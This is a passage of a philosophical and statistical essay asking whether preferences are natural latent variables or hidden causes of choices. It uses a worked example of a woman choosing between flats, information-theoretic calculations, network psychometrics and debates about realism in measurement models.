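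Suppose again that Mara's employer pays her to sign for the dark flat. On Guala's view, the payment is one of the circumstances, so she can still prefer the bright flat on equal terms. In a network that includes her behaviour, signing is a node that influences the others. She may begin to find the dark flat cosy and decide that a short commute matters more than she thought. Her choice would then be a cause of her preference, even though she made it for the money.

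The overall state of a network can still help to explain a choice. Suppose we replace one of Bob's three beliefs with his decision to vote for Obama, keeping the threshold of 0.3. With links of strength 1, he votes for Obama with a probability of 99 per cent if he endorses the other two beliefs and 3 per cent if he rejects both. With links of strength 0.1, the probabilities are 73 and 55 per cent. "He voted for Obama because he likes him" is therefore a good explanation in the strong network, but in the weak network it leaves out most of what determines his vote.

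An attitude that includes the vote can't also cause it, which is Edwards's objection about parts and wholes. In the voting study, Dalege and colleagues kept the vote separate from the ten beliefs and feelings they used to predict it. Even so, Bob's liking for Obama is not an additional cause alongside these reactions. It may be better to think of a strongly connected network as one possible causal basis for a disposition in Guala's sense. Bob would vote for Obama in a wide range of circumstances, although his hope might move him in one and his belief in Obama's competence in another.

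## Whether only the reflective model gives redundancy

A reflective latent variable can fail redundancy badly, and some formative composites satisfy it almost perfectly. Redundancy may seem exclusive to reflective variables because reflective indicators all carry information about the same variable, while formative indicators each contribute a different part of one. If it were, only reflective variables could be natural, and showing that preferences are natural latents would also show that they are hidden causes. Small examples, with the errors calculated in bits, show when reflective variables fail redundancy and when composites satisfy it.

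### A preference behind noisy choices

Suppose Mara prefers either bright flats or dark ones, and an observer initially thinks the two equally likely. Whenever she chooses between a bright flat and a dark one, she follows her preference with 80 per cent probability, which corresponds to a utility difference of about 1.4 in the logistic model of choice. Her lapses are independent of one another, so her choices are independent given her preference, and the mediation error is exactly zero.

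Redundancy is a different matter. The observer begins with 1 bit of uncertainty about Mara's preference. After seeing one choice, the observer is 80 per cent sure of it, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

So one choice removes little more than a quarter of the uncertainty about Mara's preference. If the observables are two single choices, her preference is a worse candidate for a natural latent than a constant is. The constant's only error is the 0.10 bits of information that the two choices share, which is small because they agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The preference has two redundancy errors of 0.72 bits each, or 1.44 bits in total.

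Uncertainty about Mara's preference falls quickly as she makes more choices. Each choice of a bright flat multiplies the odds that she prefers bright flats by four, and each choice of a dark one divides them by four. If she takes the bright flat six times out of nine, she has chosen bright three more times than dark, so the odds are 4³, or 64 to 1. A five-to-four split leaves them at 4 to 1, the same as after a single choice, but a split that close happens only 8 per cent of the time. Averaged over all possible splits, nine choices leave 0.08 bits of uncertainty.

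The table compares Mara's preference with a constant when the observables are two equal-sized blocks of choices. All figures are in bits.

| Choices in each block | Uncertainty left by one block | Total error of the preference | Total error of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

The preference overtakes the constant at five choices per block. Less reliable choices require larger blocks. If Mara followed her preference only 55 per cent of the time, a block would need about 400 choices to do as well as a block of nine does here. Over that many choices she would probably get bored, remember her earlier answers or change her mind, and then the choices would no longer be independent given a single fixed preference.

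The reflective model therefore guarantees mediation but not redundancy. The degree of redundancy depends on how many indicators there are and how strongly the latent variable affects each one.

### A majority of independent reasons

As an example of a formative model, suppose Mara cares about light, noise and rent. Each of these favours either the bright flat or the dark one, with equal probability and independently of the other two. Her preference is by definition a composite of the three, the flat that at least two of them favour.

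If we learn only that light favours the bright flat, the majority of reasons also favours it unless noise and rent both favour the other flat, which has a probability of one quarter. Knowing one reason therefore makes us 75 per cent sure which flat the majority favours, with 0.81 bits of uncertainty remaining.

The composite also fails mediation. Suppose we know that the majority favours the bright flat. Either all three reasons favour it or exactly one counts against it, which gives four equally likely cases. If we then learn that light counts against it, we know that noise and rent both favour it. Given the majority, each reason has an entropy of 0.81 bits, which makes 2.43 bits for the three, but four equally likely cases have an entropy of only 2 bits. The 0.43-bit difference is the mediation error. All of this dependence comes from conditioning on the majority, as it did with income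 and education among people of equal socioeconomic status.

No composite that varies can be exactly redundant over independent components. A constant mediates perfectly between such components. Wentworth and Lorell prove, in the first theorem about natural latents, that any mediator determines any redundant variable, and a constant can determine only another constant. By the approximate version of the theorem, a composite's redundancy errors for any two of the components must add up to at least its entropy, which is 1 bit for a majority vote. The errors for light and noise are 0.81 bits each with a majority vote, and would be 0 and 1 if light alone determined the composite.

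Larger blocks made the hidden preference redundant, but they don't do the same for the majority. Suppose Mara has a very large number of independent reasons, which we divide into two halves. We look at the first half and find that it favours the bright flat by z standard deviations. The margin in the second half is approximately normal with the same spread, so the overall majority favours the bright flat with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Before we look, z is itself a draw from the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The uncertainty left by one half of the reasons is therefore the average entropy of a yes-or-no variable whose probability is uniform on that range:

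1/(2 ln 2) = 0.72 bits

This is almost the same as the figure for a single choice in the first example, but only by coincidence. In that example, going from one choice to nine greatly reduced the uncertainty. Here, half of the reasons leave the same uncertainty whether there are a thousand or a million in total. Adding reasons doesn't remove the mediation error either. For any composite of two independent blocks, the redundancy errors add up to the composite's entropy plus its mediation error, so the mediation error here is 0.72 + 0.72 − 1, or 0.44 bits.

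Weighted sums behave similarly. If a flat's score is the sum of 20 uncorrelated attributes with equal weights and spreads, ten of them account for half of its variance. With 200 attributes, it takes 100 to account for half. By contrast, ten reflective indicators with loadings of 0.7 account for 91 per cent of the variance of their latent variable, and 100 account for 99 per cent.

The composite does better under the weaker version of redundancy, which uses all the observables except one. With 101 reasons, the missing one matters only if the other 100 are tied. That happens 8 per cent of the time, so the average uncertainty about the composite is 0.08 bits, and it approaches zero as the number of reasons grows.

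But the mediation error rises slightly, from 0.43 bits with three reasons towards 0.54 bits as the number of reasons grows. Knowing the majority reduces the joint entropy of the reasons by exactly 1 bit. It reduces the entropy of each separate reason only slightly, since with 101 reasons each agrees with the majority only 54 per cent of the time. The sum of these separate reductions tends to 1/(π ln 2), or 0.46 bits. The mediation error is the rest of the bit, which is the dependence that remains among the reasons once the majority is known.

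### Redundancy without a hidden common cause

These failures all depend on the components being independent, which the formative model allows but doesn't require. If something makes the components agree, their composite can be natural.

The simplest way to get agreement is copying. Suppose Mara signs for one of the flats, and when a friend later asks which she prefers, she names the one she signed for. Her choice causes her report, and the two need no other common cause. We can tell from either one which flat she signed for, so that variable is redundant, and like any copy of an observable it also mediates. If we code the bright flat as 1 and the dark one as 0, the average of the choice and the report is a composite that always equals the choice, so it is an exact natural latent. If Mara misremembered 5 per cent of the time, the choice would still mediate perfectly, but the report would leave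 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the choice.

Redundancy of this kind is easy to produce, and we usually wouldn't want to count the report as a second measurement. But researchers who have only the choice and the report can't tell from the agreement between the two whether one preference caused both.

A composite can also be natural because its components share a cause. Flats on higher floors tend to be both lighter and quieter, so a score built from light and noise partly tracks the floor. A composite of choices can track a shared cause in the same way. Suppose an economist with no interest in mental states looks at Mara's two blocks of nine choices and defines her preference as the kind of flat she took most often in the first block. The first block determines this composite exactly, and the second leaves 0.20 bits of uncertainty about it. The mediation error adds 0.05 bits, for a total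 of 0.25 bits. This is slightly worse than the 0.17 bits for the hidden preference and much better than the 0.84 bits for a constant. The economist's composite agrees with the hidden preference 98 per cent of the time.

Psychometricians rely on this closeness when they add up the answers to a test. According to *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, in a wide range of models with essentially one latent variable, the sum score is a consistent estimator of people's order on that variable, meaning that with enough questions it ranks people as the latent variable does.

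The two can coincide when the number of choices is infinite. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) describes an interpretation of latent variables as behaviour domains, on which a person's ability at addition is roughly their total score on an infinite set of addition problems. If Mara made infinitely many choices, she would take the bright flat in either 80 or 20 per cent of them, and her hidden preference could be inferred from this frequency without error. A behaviourist who defines preference by all the choices she would make, and a mentalist who defines it as the cause of those choices, would then have variables that carry the same information.

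The mentalist can reply that the composite is natural only because a hidden preference makes the choices agree. That is true in this example, but it is a claim about why the choices agree. Naturalness depends only on the joint probabilities, which are the same whichever variable we call the preference.

### Networks with two states

In a network, the indicators can agree without copying one another and without any hidden cause. For example, nine favourable or unfavourable reactions to a flat might all be linked to one another with a strength of 0.5 and have thresholds of zero, in the Ising model that Dalege and colleagues use for attitudes. A pattern with one dissenting reaction is then e⁻⁸ times as probable as a unanimous one. Any of the nine reactions could be the dissenter, so a single dissent is about 0.3 per cent as common as unanimity, and all nine reactions agree 99.7 per cent of the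 time.

The majority of the reactions is a composite, but any single reaction leaves only 0.004 bits of uncertainty about it, and the mediation error is below 0.001 bits. This is far better than the result for Mara's hidden preference with single choices, even though the reactions have no common cause. The result depends on the strength of the links. With links of strength 0.2, a single reaction leaves 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the mediation error is 0.13 bits. With links of strength 0.1, these rise to 0.82 and 0.17 bits, so the majority is about as uninformative a summary as the majority of three independent reasons.

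Dalege, Haslbeck and Marsman (2022), in *Idealized Modeling of Psychological Dynamics*, simulated a network of ten reactions to show how this happens. They varied the network's temperature, which determines how randomly it behaves. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as strengthening all the links and thresholds. The sum of the reactions fluctuated around zero at a high temperature, but at a low temperature it was usually close to one of the extremes, −10 or 10, and occasionally moved from one to the other.

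They interpret a low temperature as a sign that the person cares about the object or is thinking about it. If so, Mara could have a natural preference about flats while she is looking for one, and only a loose collection of reactions at other times.

A network with two states can also make a preference natural over time. Wentworth and Lorell give the general case of a system that changes randomly step by step, where one component of its state almost certainly stays the same over some period while everything else gets scrambled. The stable component is then approximately a natural latent between the states at the start and end of the period. In a strongly linked network, the stable component would be whether the reactions are mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable. We could find this out from Mara's reactions today or next week, but knowing which reactions go against the majority today would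 barely help us predict which ones will do so next week.

The period has to be short enough that the network rarely switches during it. New information can shorten it, but strongly linked attitudes are hard to change. When Dalege and colleagues gradually shifted the thresholds from unfavourable to favourable, a low-temperature network stayed unfavourable well past the point where a high-temperature one had changed.

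### One distribution, three causal stories

A network and a reflective model can match exactly. In *Three representations of the Ising model*, Kruis and Maris (2016) prove that three mechanisms can give the same probabilities for a set of yes-or-no variables. The variables may share a hidden common cause, as in a reflective model, or influence one another, as in a network, or they may be independent, with the researcher seeing only cases in which they had a certain effect.

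Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common answers to each of two questions, and 73 per cent of people give the same answer to both. A link of 0.5 between the answers would produce this result. So would a hidden yes-or-no state that each answer matches 84 per cent of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is 0.73. The answers could also be independent in the population, if people who gave two different answers were only 37 per cent as likely to end up in the data as people who gave the same answer to both.

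For larger networks, the proof uses an identity that the physicist Mark Kac applied to a model of magnets in the 1960s. If all the links are equal, the probability of a pattern of reactions contains the factor exp(σS²), where S is the sum of the reactions and σ (sigma) is half the strength of a link. The square of the sum contains products of different reactions, and these make the reactions depend on one another. Kac's identity replaces the exponential of a square with an integral over a new variable, θ (theta):

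exp(a²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2aθ − θ²) dθ

With a = √σ·S, the sum S no longer appears as a square. The exponential of a sum is a product, so for any fixed value of θ the probability splits into one factor for each reaction. The reactions are therefore independent given θ, which is local independence. Once we rescale θ, a person endorses reaction i with probability

1 / (1 + e^−2(τᵢ + θ))

where τᵢ is the reaction's threshold in the network. This is the Rasch model, which psychometricians use for tests. In a test, θ is the person's ability and τᵢ is how easy the question is. Kruis and Maris extend the result to networks with unequal links, which may need several latent variables instead of one.

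So θ mediates exactly, whether the links are strong or weak, but it isn't redundant. As Marsman and colleagues note, θ still has a variance of 2σ when we know all the reactions, and adding more reactions doesn't reduce it. In the network of nine with links of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71. However, if all nine reactions are favourable, the mean of θ is 4.5, so θ is almost certainly positive. The approximate natural latent is therefore the sign of θ, which nearly always matches the majority of the reactions. If the links are weak, θ is often close to zero and a single reaction is weak evidence of its sign.

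A researcher could easily mistake data from such a network for the effects of a common cause. Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with 20 equally linked reactions and created 25 data sets for each link strength, σ. They then fitted a Rasch model in which θ was normally distributed, as researchers commonly assume. By their test, this model fitted when σ was below about 0.027 but not when it was about 0.033. The normal distribution failed because a strongly linked network has two states, which give the distribution of θ two peaks. When they let θ follow a mixture of two normal distributions, the model fitted at every strength they tried. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a hidden cause, and even two clear peaks could come from either two kinds of people or one network with two states.

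Networks with unequal links have the further problem that the same network can yield strikingly different sets of loadings, as Marsman and colleagues show. The loadings depend on the values chosen for some numbers that don't affect the probabilities. Alice and Bob, the two agents in the theory of natural latents, could therefore agree on everything observable and still describe it with different factors. Only a natural latent over those observables would be guaranteed to follow from both sets of factors.

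The selection mechanism gives another counterexample, this time with a formative variable. Kruis and Maris mention that socioeconomic status, a compound score, can be the common effect. Suppose that Mara's fellow flat hunters have independent reasons, but only those whose reasons nearly all point the same way ever sign a lease. The direction in which most of a person's reasons point may well be a natural latent over the separate reasons among those who sign, even though it is not one among all flat hunters. The selection has to favour agreement in either direction. If only people with a high total score signed, independent reasons would become negatively correlated, as Marsman and colleagues point out for effects that depend linearly on their causes.

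We can still distinguish a common cause from a network by intervening. If the nine reactions had a common cause, forcing one to be unfavourable would not affect the other eight. In the strongly linked network, most of the others would eventually be unfavourable more than 99.9 per cent of the time, although this might take a long while if the network started out favourable. Neither outcome follows from the probabilities that the two models share. However natural a latent variable is, we may therefore not know whether it causes its indicators.

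### Natural over choices but not over reasons

Preference has both ingredients and effects, so we can combine the first two examples. Suppose light, noise and rent are independent, Mara prefers the flat that is better on at least two of them, and she follows this preference in 80 per cent of her choices. This is a multiple indicators, multiple causes model without a residual. Whether the preference is natural depends on which observables we consider (all figures are in bits).

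| Observables | Redundancy errors | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three reasons separately | 0.81 each | 0.43 |
| One reason, and a block of nine choices | 0.81 and 0.08 | 0 |
| All three reasons together, and a block of nine choices | 0 and 0.08 | 0 |
| Two blocks of nine choices | 0.08 each | 0 |

Mara's preference is approximately natural over the observables in the last two rows, but not over those in the first two. The third row is perhaps the most interesting for mentalists, because there the preference is a bottleneck between the reasons that shaped it and the choices it leads to. The reasons determine it completely, the choices nearly determine it, and the reasons affect the choices only through it. If rent also affected her choices directly, for instance because she sometimes couldn't afford the flat she preferred, the mediation error would no longer be zero.

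The choice of observables also affects who has to share the concept of Mara's preference. Anyone who explains the connection between her two blocks of choices must use a variable that mediates between them. The first theorem implies that this variable leaves at most 0.17 bits of uncertainty about her preference. Someone who wants to explain only how her reasons relate to each other needs no latent variable, because the reasons are independent, and could know all her views on light, noise and rent without needing the concept of her overall preference.

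It would be worrying if we could divide the observables however we liked. A reader's comment on *Natural Latents: The Math* suggests that our freedom is limited, because observers receive their evidence at particular places and times, which already settles much of the division. This works well for choices, since Mara makes each one on a separate occasion, but less well for reasons, because we can't tell from time or place whether "light" and "a view of the park" are one reason or two.

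Even a single occasion can contain too much. Another comment on the same post imagines taking a doughnut from each of three boxes. All three boxes have the same proportion of big to small doughnuts, but only two have the same proportion of vanilla to chocolate. The size ratio doesn't mediate, because it leaves the flavours in those two boxes correlated, while the flavour ratio can't be redundant, because the third box says nothing about it. One reply proposes treating size and flavour as separate observables, so that there can be a natural latent over the sizes alone. (Each "doughnut" would have to be a large sample, since one doughnut says little about a ratio.)

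Mara's evaluations could have the same structure. Perhaps her choices, ratings and rent offers all depend on how much she likes light, while her ratings and her spoken answers also depend on a wish to please the letting agent. There might then be a natural latent over the parts of her behaviour that concern light, but not over her behaviour as a whole. The reply also acknowledges the danger that a determined analyst could probably find some such division for almost any set of variables. The division therefore needs a justification besides the fact that it produces a natural latent.

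The original claim is true only with qualifications. A variable built from independent components can't be natural over those components, or over blocks of them, unless it hardly varies. This rules out many formative variables, such as an index of unrelated stressful events. A reflective variable is natural over blocks of its indicators if the indicators are independent given the variable and each block nearly determines the variable. But a composite can also be natural if its components agree strongly enough and the composite accounts for their agreement. The components may agree because they share a cause, because they influence one another, or because of how the cases were selected.

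For preference, this means mentalists can't infer a hidden cause from redundancy alone. Behaviourists and network theorists can also use natural latents, but their views don't guarantee that these exist. We need data to tell whether one block of Mara's choices predicts her preference as well as another, and whether her ratings and rent offers indicate the same preference as her choices.

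## Whether the latent variable must be real, and real in each person

Whether a latent variable is natural depends only on the probabilities of the observables, so a natural latent over Mara's choices could be a state of her mind or an economist's summary. Borsboom and colleagues argue that choosing a reflective model commits a researcher to its latent variable being real, because the model makes sense only if it is. They also argue that a real latent variable can explain how people differ without causing anything within any one of them. The second claim matters for preference because we usually want to know what Mara prefers, not just how she differs from other flat hunters.

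### Something to be wrong about

In the equations, η is a mathematical symbol. In practice, researchers work with a number they calculate from someone's answers, usually a weighted sum. They call this number an estimate, but it isn't an estimate of the symbol, so an economist who calculates a utility difference from Mara's choices must think of it as an estimate of something in the world.

Entity realists hold that the latent variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. Constructivists regard it as a useful fiction, and operationalists think it is only the calculated number. Borsboom and colleagues argue that only entity realism fits the way researchers use reflective models.

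They begin with the choice of model. The mathematics does not favour arrows out of the latent variable over arrows into it. Someone who thinks that people are dominant before they see the questionnaire, and that their dominance causes their answers, has a reason to draw the arrows outwards, while someone who thinks of dominance as a summary of the answers does not. This is mostly a point about motives, though, and an economist could choose a reflective model because it is familiar and fits well, without having any view about Mara's mind.

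The argument from error is stronger. If John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, we may conclude that he is more intelligent, and we can use the model to work out how likely we are to be wrong. That probability makes sense only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. Borsboom and colleagues quote the psychometrician Samuel Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist".

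Mara, for example, follows her preference in 80 per cent of her choices. If she takes the dark flat on two occasions out of three, an observer who started with even odds should conclude that she prefers dark flats, with a 20 per cent chance of being mistaken. If her preference were simply whatever she took most often on those three occasions, the observer could not be mistaken.

But this argument requires only a fact beyond the data, and that fact need not cause the data. Clarke's economist, who uses "preference" as shorthand for what Mara would choose in many circumstances, can also be mistaken after seeing three choices. We can even be wrong about a composite such as socioeconomic status if people misreport their incomes.

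To show that preferences are hidden causes of choices, a realist needs a case where we could know every choice a person would make and still be wrong about what they prefer. Adam, who compulsively buys kitchenware, may be such a case. Suppose he would buy saucepans in any shop on any day. If we say he doesn't really want them, we are saying that his choices don't reflect his preferences, and no further facts about his choices could make that true.

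The argument also shows only that estimation makes an assumption, and the assumption can be false. Borsboom and colleagues point out that Bayesian statisticians make the same assumption. They spread a total probability of 1 over the possible values, so they are certain that one of them is right. The observer with even odds is certain that Mara prefers either bright flats or dark ones. Suppose she has no such preference and, like Joe in the cafeteria, takes whatever is put in front of her first. If the agent happens to show her the bright flat first six times in a row, the observer will put the odds that she prefers bright flats at 4,096 to 1.

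A model can fit the data well even if its latent variable isn't real. Wood showed in 1978 that coin tosses, treated as answers to a test, fit the Rasch model perfectly. Suppes and Zanotti proved in 1981 that any three yes-or-no variables with a joint distribution are conditionally independent given some latent variable. Correlations also don't establish whether a latent variable is continuous or categorical. A model with five continuous factors implies the same covariances as one with six types of people, so the five-factor model of personality might describe six personality types.

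### One variable for every test

Operationalists hold that a variable is nothing but the result of a procedure, which implies that a different procedure measures a different variable. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of a test with three questions, a, b and c. The variable behind a and b would differ from the variable behind b and c, so the three questions could not all measure the same variable. An operationalist also could not make sense of adaptive tests, which give different questions to different people but place everyone on the same scale.

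An operationalist about preference would have to say that Mara's choices reveal one preference and her ratings another. If her friend inferred from her choices that she prefers the dark flat, and the agent inferred from her ratings that she prefers the bright one, they would not be disagreeing. Preference reversals would no longer be inconsistencies, since there would be no reason to expect a choice and a price to match. Some psychologists might accept that about choices and prices. But the operationalist also has to say that Monday's choices and Tuesday's reveal different preferences if the lists of flats differ. We could then never use one set of choices to predict another on the grounds that both show the same preference.

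Constructivists can avoid this by saying that one useful fiction covers many procedures. Borsboom and colleagues object that researchers routinely assume a model is true, for instance when they calculate how well it fits. A constructivist has to replace "true" with "empirically adequate", meaning that the model fits the observations, but different models can fit the same observations.

Suppose two choices correlate at 0.64, as do two ratings, and each choice correlates with each rating at 0.32. These figures fit a model with two preferences, one behind the choices and one behind the ratings, in which every loading is 0.8 and the preferences correlate at 0.5. They fit equally well a model with one preference, in which the loadings are 0.8 on the choices and 0.4 on the ratings, and the errors in the two ratings have a covariance of 0.48, perhaps because some people give high marks to everything.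 If "true" only means "fits", assuming that the two-preference model is true amounts to assuming that the one-preference model is true, so we would be estimating the correlation between two preferences on the assumption that there is only one.

Realists can accept that a model is wrong in some details and close enough in others. But they think Mara has either one preference here or two, even if nobody has the data to tell which.

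### Testing a hypothesis without believing in it

Hood (2013), in *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism*, accepts only part of this argument. A reflective model is a hypothesis, and people can propose and test a hypothesis without believing it. A psychologist can therefore choose a reflective model and remain agnostic about whether its latent variable exists. In Hood's view, the psychologist does need "minimal epistemic realism", the belief that evidence could in principle justify hypotheses about unobservable things, because otherwise there would be no point in testing the model. But Hood thinks that estimating a particular person's ability requires believing that the ability exists.

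In *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Peterson tries to loosen both commitments. If psychologists can test for an ability without believing in it, they can also estimate it without believing in it, as long as they think it might exist. This seems right, but the estimate is then conditional on the ability existing. An agnostic economist can say that if Mara has a stable preference, there is a 20 per cent chance that it is for bright flats. That is enough for a forecast, but not for telling Mara that she is mistaken about what she prefers, because she can be mistaken only if she has a preference.

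Peterson argues mainly against minimal epistemic realism. Following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, he holds that accepting a model only requires believing that it is empirically adequate. If good fit justified believing that a model is true, he argues, a psychologist could be justified in believing two models that contradict each other. His example is a 12-question survey, answered by 1,200 people, about the needs for autonomy, competence and good relationships at work. A common rule for assigning questions to needs keeps all 12, while a stricter rule discards any question that is even weakly related to a second need, which leaves six. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.9 is acceptable, the 12-question model scores 0.946 and the six-question model 0.998.

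The example is not very convincing. On a reflective reading, dropping questions doesn't change the variable, so both models could describe the same three needs. Peterson treats the models as rivals because they define their factors by different questions, which is close to the operationalism that Borsboom and colleagues reject. The models also differ on whether some of the questions reflect a second need, but a psychologist could investigate that.

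Peterson could have used better examples, such as the pair of models for choices and ratings, or a network model that matches a common-cause model exactly. A realist could still reply that, although the data don't justify believing either of two rival models that fit equally well, Hood claims only that some evidence could justify a choice between them. For a network and a common cause, an intervention could provide that evidence.

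Hood also asks why anyone who wants only empirical adequacy would prefer a reflective model, since formative models can fit the data too. Peterson answers that the reflective model explains why people's answers vary, and that any empirically adequate answer to a why-question can be an explanation, even if it doesn't describe the causal structure of the world. How much this concedes depends on which observations the model must fit. If they include the results of experiments, an empiricist who accepts a reflective model of preference must expect that paying Mara to sign for the dark flat won't change her ratings. A realist expects the same result and also has a belief about why it occurs. If the observations are limited to a completed survey, the empiricist has no reason to expect any particular result from an intervention.

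Guyon (2018), in *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, accepts only reflective models of psychological attributes but doesn't think these attributes are independent of how people see them. On his pragmatist view, an attribute emerges from processes in the brain, but people classify it by how it manifests and its role in social life. Someone has an attribute only if it has manifestations that people can perceive. Socioeconomic status has causes but no such manifestations, so Guyon regards it as an index rather than a psychological attribute.

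On this view, Mara's reasons could cause her preference, but we could learn what it is only from her choices, ratings and reports. This fits how we usually ascribe preferences, and it means a reflective model doesn't need the strongest kind of realism. But if a preference is real only insofar as it shows in behaviour, it becomes harder to say that all of someone's behaviour could misrepresent what they want.

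### Differences between people and causes within them

Most reflective models in psychology are based on data from many people who each answered once. Suppose 73 per cent of the people at a certain level of η choose the bright flat. Each of them might choose it on 73 per cent of occasions, or 73 in every 100 might always choose it and the other 27 never. If everyone chose again independently of their first choice, 61 per cent would repeat it in the first case and all of them would in the second. But people remember what they chose, so psychometricians describe the ideal experiment as one in which people are brainwashed between trials.

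Local homogeneity is the assumption that the same model holds within each person as between people. Borsboom and colleagues stress that it doesn't follow from the rest of the model. Suppose people who are fussier about flats care more about both light and quiet. Each person's attention also shifts from day to day, so that when Mara cares more about light, she cares less about quiet by the same amount. If fussiness has a variance of 1 and the daily shifts a variance of 0.25, a single survey will show a correlation of (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25), or 0.6, between the two concerns. A researcher might reasonably explain this by a common cause. But if we followed Mara over many days, her two answers would have a correlation of −1.

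Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which Peter Molenaar and colleagues demonstrated the problem. Molenaar's team gave each simulated person a separate model, so that one person's answers varied over time with a single factor, another's with two, and so on. They then analysed everyone's answers at a single moment. A model with one or two factors fitted these data very well, even when most of the simulated people had a different structure. In a 1998 study of real people, Borkenau and Ostendorf found that the five factors that describe personality differences between people don't match the way individuals vary over time.

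Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a reflective model fitted to differences between people supports a causal claim only about those differences. They illustrate this with Einstein answering a question on an intelligence test. He sees the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This process involves perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence isn't one of the steps. We can say that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent, but they think this only compares him with less intelligent people. With height, Einstein can put on platform shoes and reach the same shelf as a taller man, so a change in his height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people, but nobody has shown that this is also true of intelligence.

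They distinguish three kinds of psychological variable by how each relates to individuals. A locally homogeneous variable has the same structure within each person as between people. Moods and states of arousal are plausible examples, because I may differ from my calmer self in the same way that I differ from a calmer person. Preferences could be like this if long winters shifted Mara's choices, ratings and rent offers towards bright flats, in the same proportions as those responses differ between her and someone who cares less about light.

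A locally heterogeneous variable has a clear structure between people, but its structure within a person differs from one person to another. Psychologists have debated whether good and bad feelings about something are two ends of one scale or two separate systems. The answer may vary from person to person, though both sides usually assume it is the same for everyone. Similarly, Mara's ratings and offers might rise and fall together while Tom's vary separately.

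A locally irrelevant variable differs between people but has no structure over time within any of them. A perfectly stable trait would be an example, because a person's repeated answers would vary only through error and so be almost uncorrelated from one occasion to the next. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that such a variable is a property of the population, and that we shouldn't use it to explain what an individual does.

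This last conclusion seems too strong for preferences. If Mara has preferred bright flats for 20 years, it would be odd to say that her preference can't explain why she signed the lease because it hasn't changed. Unlike intelligence, a preference is a comparison of options, not of people. "She found that the bright flat appealed to her more" could well be a step in an account of her decision, although Thoma would expect that account to contain mostly partial evaluations.

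Preferences also give us a kind of variation that stable traits lack. Even if Mara's preferences never change, her evaluations differ from flat to flat. We could show her 40 flats and record four responses to each, perhaps a rating, a rent offer, a verbal report and how often she chooses it over others. If one evaluation of each flat causes all four responses, their correlations across the flats should satisfy the same equations as the correlations between four test questions across people. This analysis would not prove that the evaluation exists, but it would test a hypothesis about Mara, because all the data would come from her.

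### Moving John or moving everyone else

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, sets out and replies to the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's argument that a latent variable can't be a cause only between people. Weinberger uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if setting X to a different value would change Y. He argues that if a variable is a cause in a population, it must be a cause in some part of that population, and ultimately in at least one person. Anyone who says that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores must therefore accept that changing John's intelligence would change his scores.

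Borsboom replies that we can change John's position on the latent variable without doing anything to John. If the variable has a normal distribution, a score of 1 means only that 84 per cent of people are below him. We could lower his score to 0 by making him less intelligent, or by making the average person more intelligent by one standard deviation. As long as we also express his test results relative to other people's, they will fall as the model predicts. Borsboom compares this with Vincenzo Nibali's win in the 2014 Tour de France. Nibali would not have worn the yellow jersey if he had finished second, but he could have finished second because someone else rode faster.

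John's position on the latent variable has meaning only in relation to other people. If everyone else died, it would no longer mean anything, but John would still be a smoker, because whether he smokes doesn't depend on anyone else.

The reply shows that we don't have to accept Weinberger's conclusion, but Borsboom doesn't recommend the alternative. He finds a purely between-person reading unsatisfying and thinks it can't support much of what psychologists do with latent variables. Someone who studies the effect of antidepressants on depression wants to know how the drugs change patients, not how to lower patients' depression relative to others by making everyone else more depressed.

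Both kinds of claim occur in discussions of preference. "Mara likes light more than most people do" is like Nibali's place in the race. It could become false if a thousand people who love sunlight moved to her town, even if she would still sign the same lease. "Mara prefers the bright flat" is more like smoking, because we can work it out from her choices alone. A psychologist who extracts a factor from a survey of flat hunters learns about the first kind of claim. To infer what Mara prefers from that factor, the psychologist has to assume local homogeneity or collect more data about her.

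### Values in a person's own model

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose that values are latent variables in a model that the person uses, not one that a researcher fits. They start from the way people talk. Someone may say they thought they wanted something but found it disappointing when they got it, which sounds like a mistaken belief about their own values. If so, people must have evidence about what they value, which is puzzling, because facts about how the world is don't seem to settle how it should be.

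They answer that the evidence consists of reward signals, meaning the brain's responses of enjoyment, disgust and so on. The brain uses these signals to estimate the person's values, much as it uses what the eyes see to estimate where things are. The signals are not themselves the values, and neither are the person's choices or stated preferences.

They illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. The person then learns that it consists of ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers their estimate of how good it is. Next they learn that it is healthy. They already believe that health is valuable, so they raise their estimate without receiving any reward signal. Finally, they reflect that people feel disgust at putting any insect in their mouths, so the disgust is weak evidence about their values, and they partly undo the earlier reduction.

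Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose someone thinks a dish is equally likely to be good or bad by their own standards. A bad dish would disgust them 80 per cent of the time, and a good one 10 per cent. If they feel disgusted, they should lower the probability that the dish is good to 11 per cent. But if they know that an automatic aversion to insects would by itself have caused disgust 90 per cent of the time, they should lower it only to 48 per cent, because the disgust is then almost no evidence that the dish is bad.

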